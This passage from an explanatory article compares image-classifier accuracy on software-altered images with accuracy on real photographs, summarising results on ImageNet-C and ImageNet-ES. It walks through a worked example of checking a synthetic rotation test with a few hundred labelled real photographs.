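The first study also retrained ResNet-50 in several ways, which tests whether gains on altered images carry over to real photographs. Adding the augmentation methods AugMix and DeepAugment raised accuracy on ImageNet-C from 51.7% to 57.4% but lowered it on ImageNet-ES from 50.4% to 49.1%. In a separate comparison, replacing half of the training images with real photographs taken under other camera settings raised accuracy on ImageNet-ES from 49.6% to 55.8% but on ImageNet-C by less than a point, so each kind of training helped mainly with the kind of image it used.

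Another of their results seems to suggest the opposite. A downloaded ResNet-50 trained with the same two augmentation methods scored 61.4% on ImageNet-ES, 11 points more than the ordinary version. But that network was also trained on a larger dataset, so the augmentation may not explain the higher score.

Both collections are imperfect substitutes for real scenes. Screens and prints are flat, so they cannot show how light falls on a solid object. Some exposures are also so dark or bright that the subject may be unrecognisable. Three people checked that the ImageNet-ES photographs were consistent and correctly aligned with the originals, but that check does not establish that each photograph still shows its class.

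### Predicting real accuracy from altered images

Wei and colleagues used these photographs to test the accuracy claim. Their 44 classifiers ranged from AlexNet to a model with 6.7 billion parameters, and many had been trained on web images. They left out one family of models at a time and predicted its accuracy on the photographs from the other families' results.

Predictions based only on accuracy on clean images were off by an average of 4.9 points for screens and 6.6 points for prints. Adding each model's accuracy and confidence on altered images reduced the average errors to 2.7 and 3.0 points. Results on altered images therefore help predict accuracy on real images, even for models trained on web data.

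This success depended on labelled real photographs and other models' results on them, which were used to convert synthetic scores to real ones. It was also limited to mild conditions, where the models averaged at least 40%. These conditions made up 44 of the 54 combinations of light and camera settings for screens, but only 51 of the 162 for prints.

The same data support a version of the weakness claim for individual pictures. Ranking pictures by confidence on altered copies, which worked well for screens, also worked for prints in mild conditions. The 20% of pictures ranked riskiest contained 45% of the failures, compared with 36% when pictures were ranked by confidence on the unaltered versions. When Wei and colleagues swapped the software results between pictures of the same class, the AUC for prints fell from about 0.80 to 0.58, so the software test was finding fragile pictures and not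 merely difficult classes. In the harshest print conditions, the AUC was 0.51, no better than chance.

### Checking a synthetic test with a few hundred real images

An owner who can collect even 200 labelled real images can check all three claims for one classifier and one condition. The classifier in the earlier rotation example got 95% of upright images right and 90% after a 15-degree rotation in software. Suppose its owner photographs 200 new parts twice, once with the camera upright and once with it tilted 15 degrees.

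The classifier gets 188 of the upright photographs right, or 94%, which agrees with the original test. It gets 164 of the tilted ones right, or 82%. That is 8 points below the software result, with a margin of error of 5.6 points, so the software test overestimated accuracy on tilted photographs. Without the upright photographs, the owner could not tell whether the tilt or something else, such as different lighting, had caused the shortfall. The margin of error on the 82% is 5.3 points, so the true accuracy could be above or below a threshold of 85%, and the owner should lower the limit or take more photographs.

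To check a weakness found with altered images, the owner can see whether the same parts fail in real ones. Software rotation of the upright photographs might cause errors on 20 of the 200 parts, and real tilt on 36, with 15 parts failing both tests. If the failures were unrelated, only about 4 parts would fail both. The software test has therefore found a real weakness, but it missed 21 of the real-tilt failures. Looking at those photographs may reveal a cause such as glare or a shadow.

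To rank two classifiers, the owner runs both on the same tilted photographs and looks only at the parts that exactly one of them gets right. If the first is right on 22 of these and the second on 8, the first leads by 7 points. If the classifiers were equally good, the probability of a split at least this uneven would be 1.6%, according to an exact test.

When labels are expensive, the approach of Wei and colleagues suggests looking harder at the images most likely to fail. The owner could rank a large batch by how well the classifier copes with altered copies, then label 100 random images from the worst 20% and 100 from the rest. If accuracy is 60% in the first group and 96% in the second, the estimate for the whole batch is

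0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 96% = 88.8%

The margin of error is 3.6 points, compared with 4.4 points for 200 images chosen at random from the whole batch. The weights matter because the 60% applies only to the images the owner expected to be difficult.

A small test set needs careful labeling because ten wrong labels among 200 images can change the measured accuracy by up to 5 points. Even in ImageNet, Wei and colleagues checked 473 test images and found 49 whose original label was not among the accepted answers in a later set of labels.

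The images should also come from several days and, if possible, several cameras, since 200 photographs from one afternoon share the same light. If the owner adjusts the software alterations until they match the real results, they will need new photographs for the next check.
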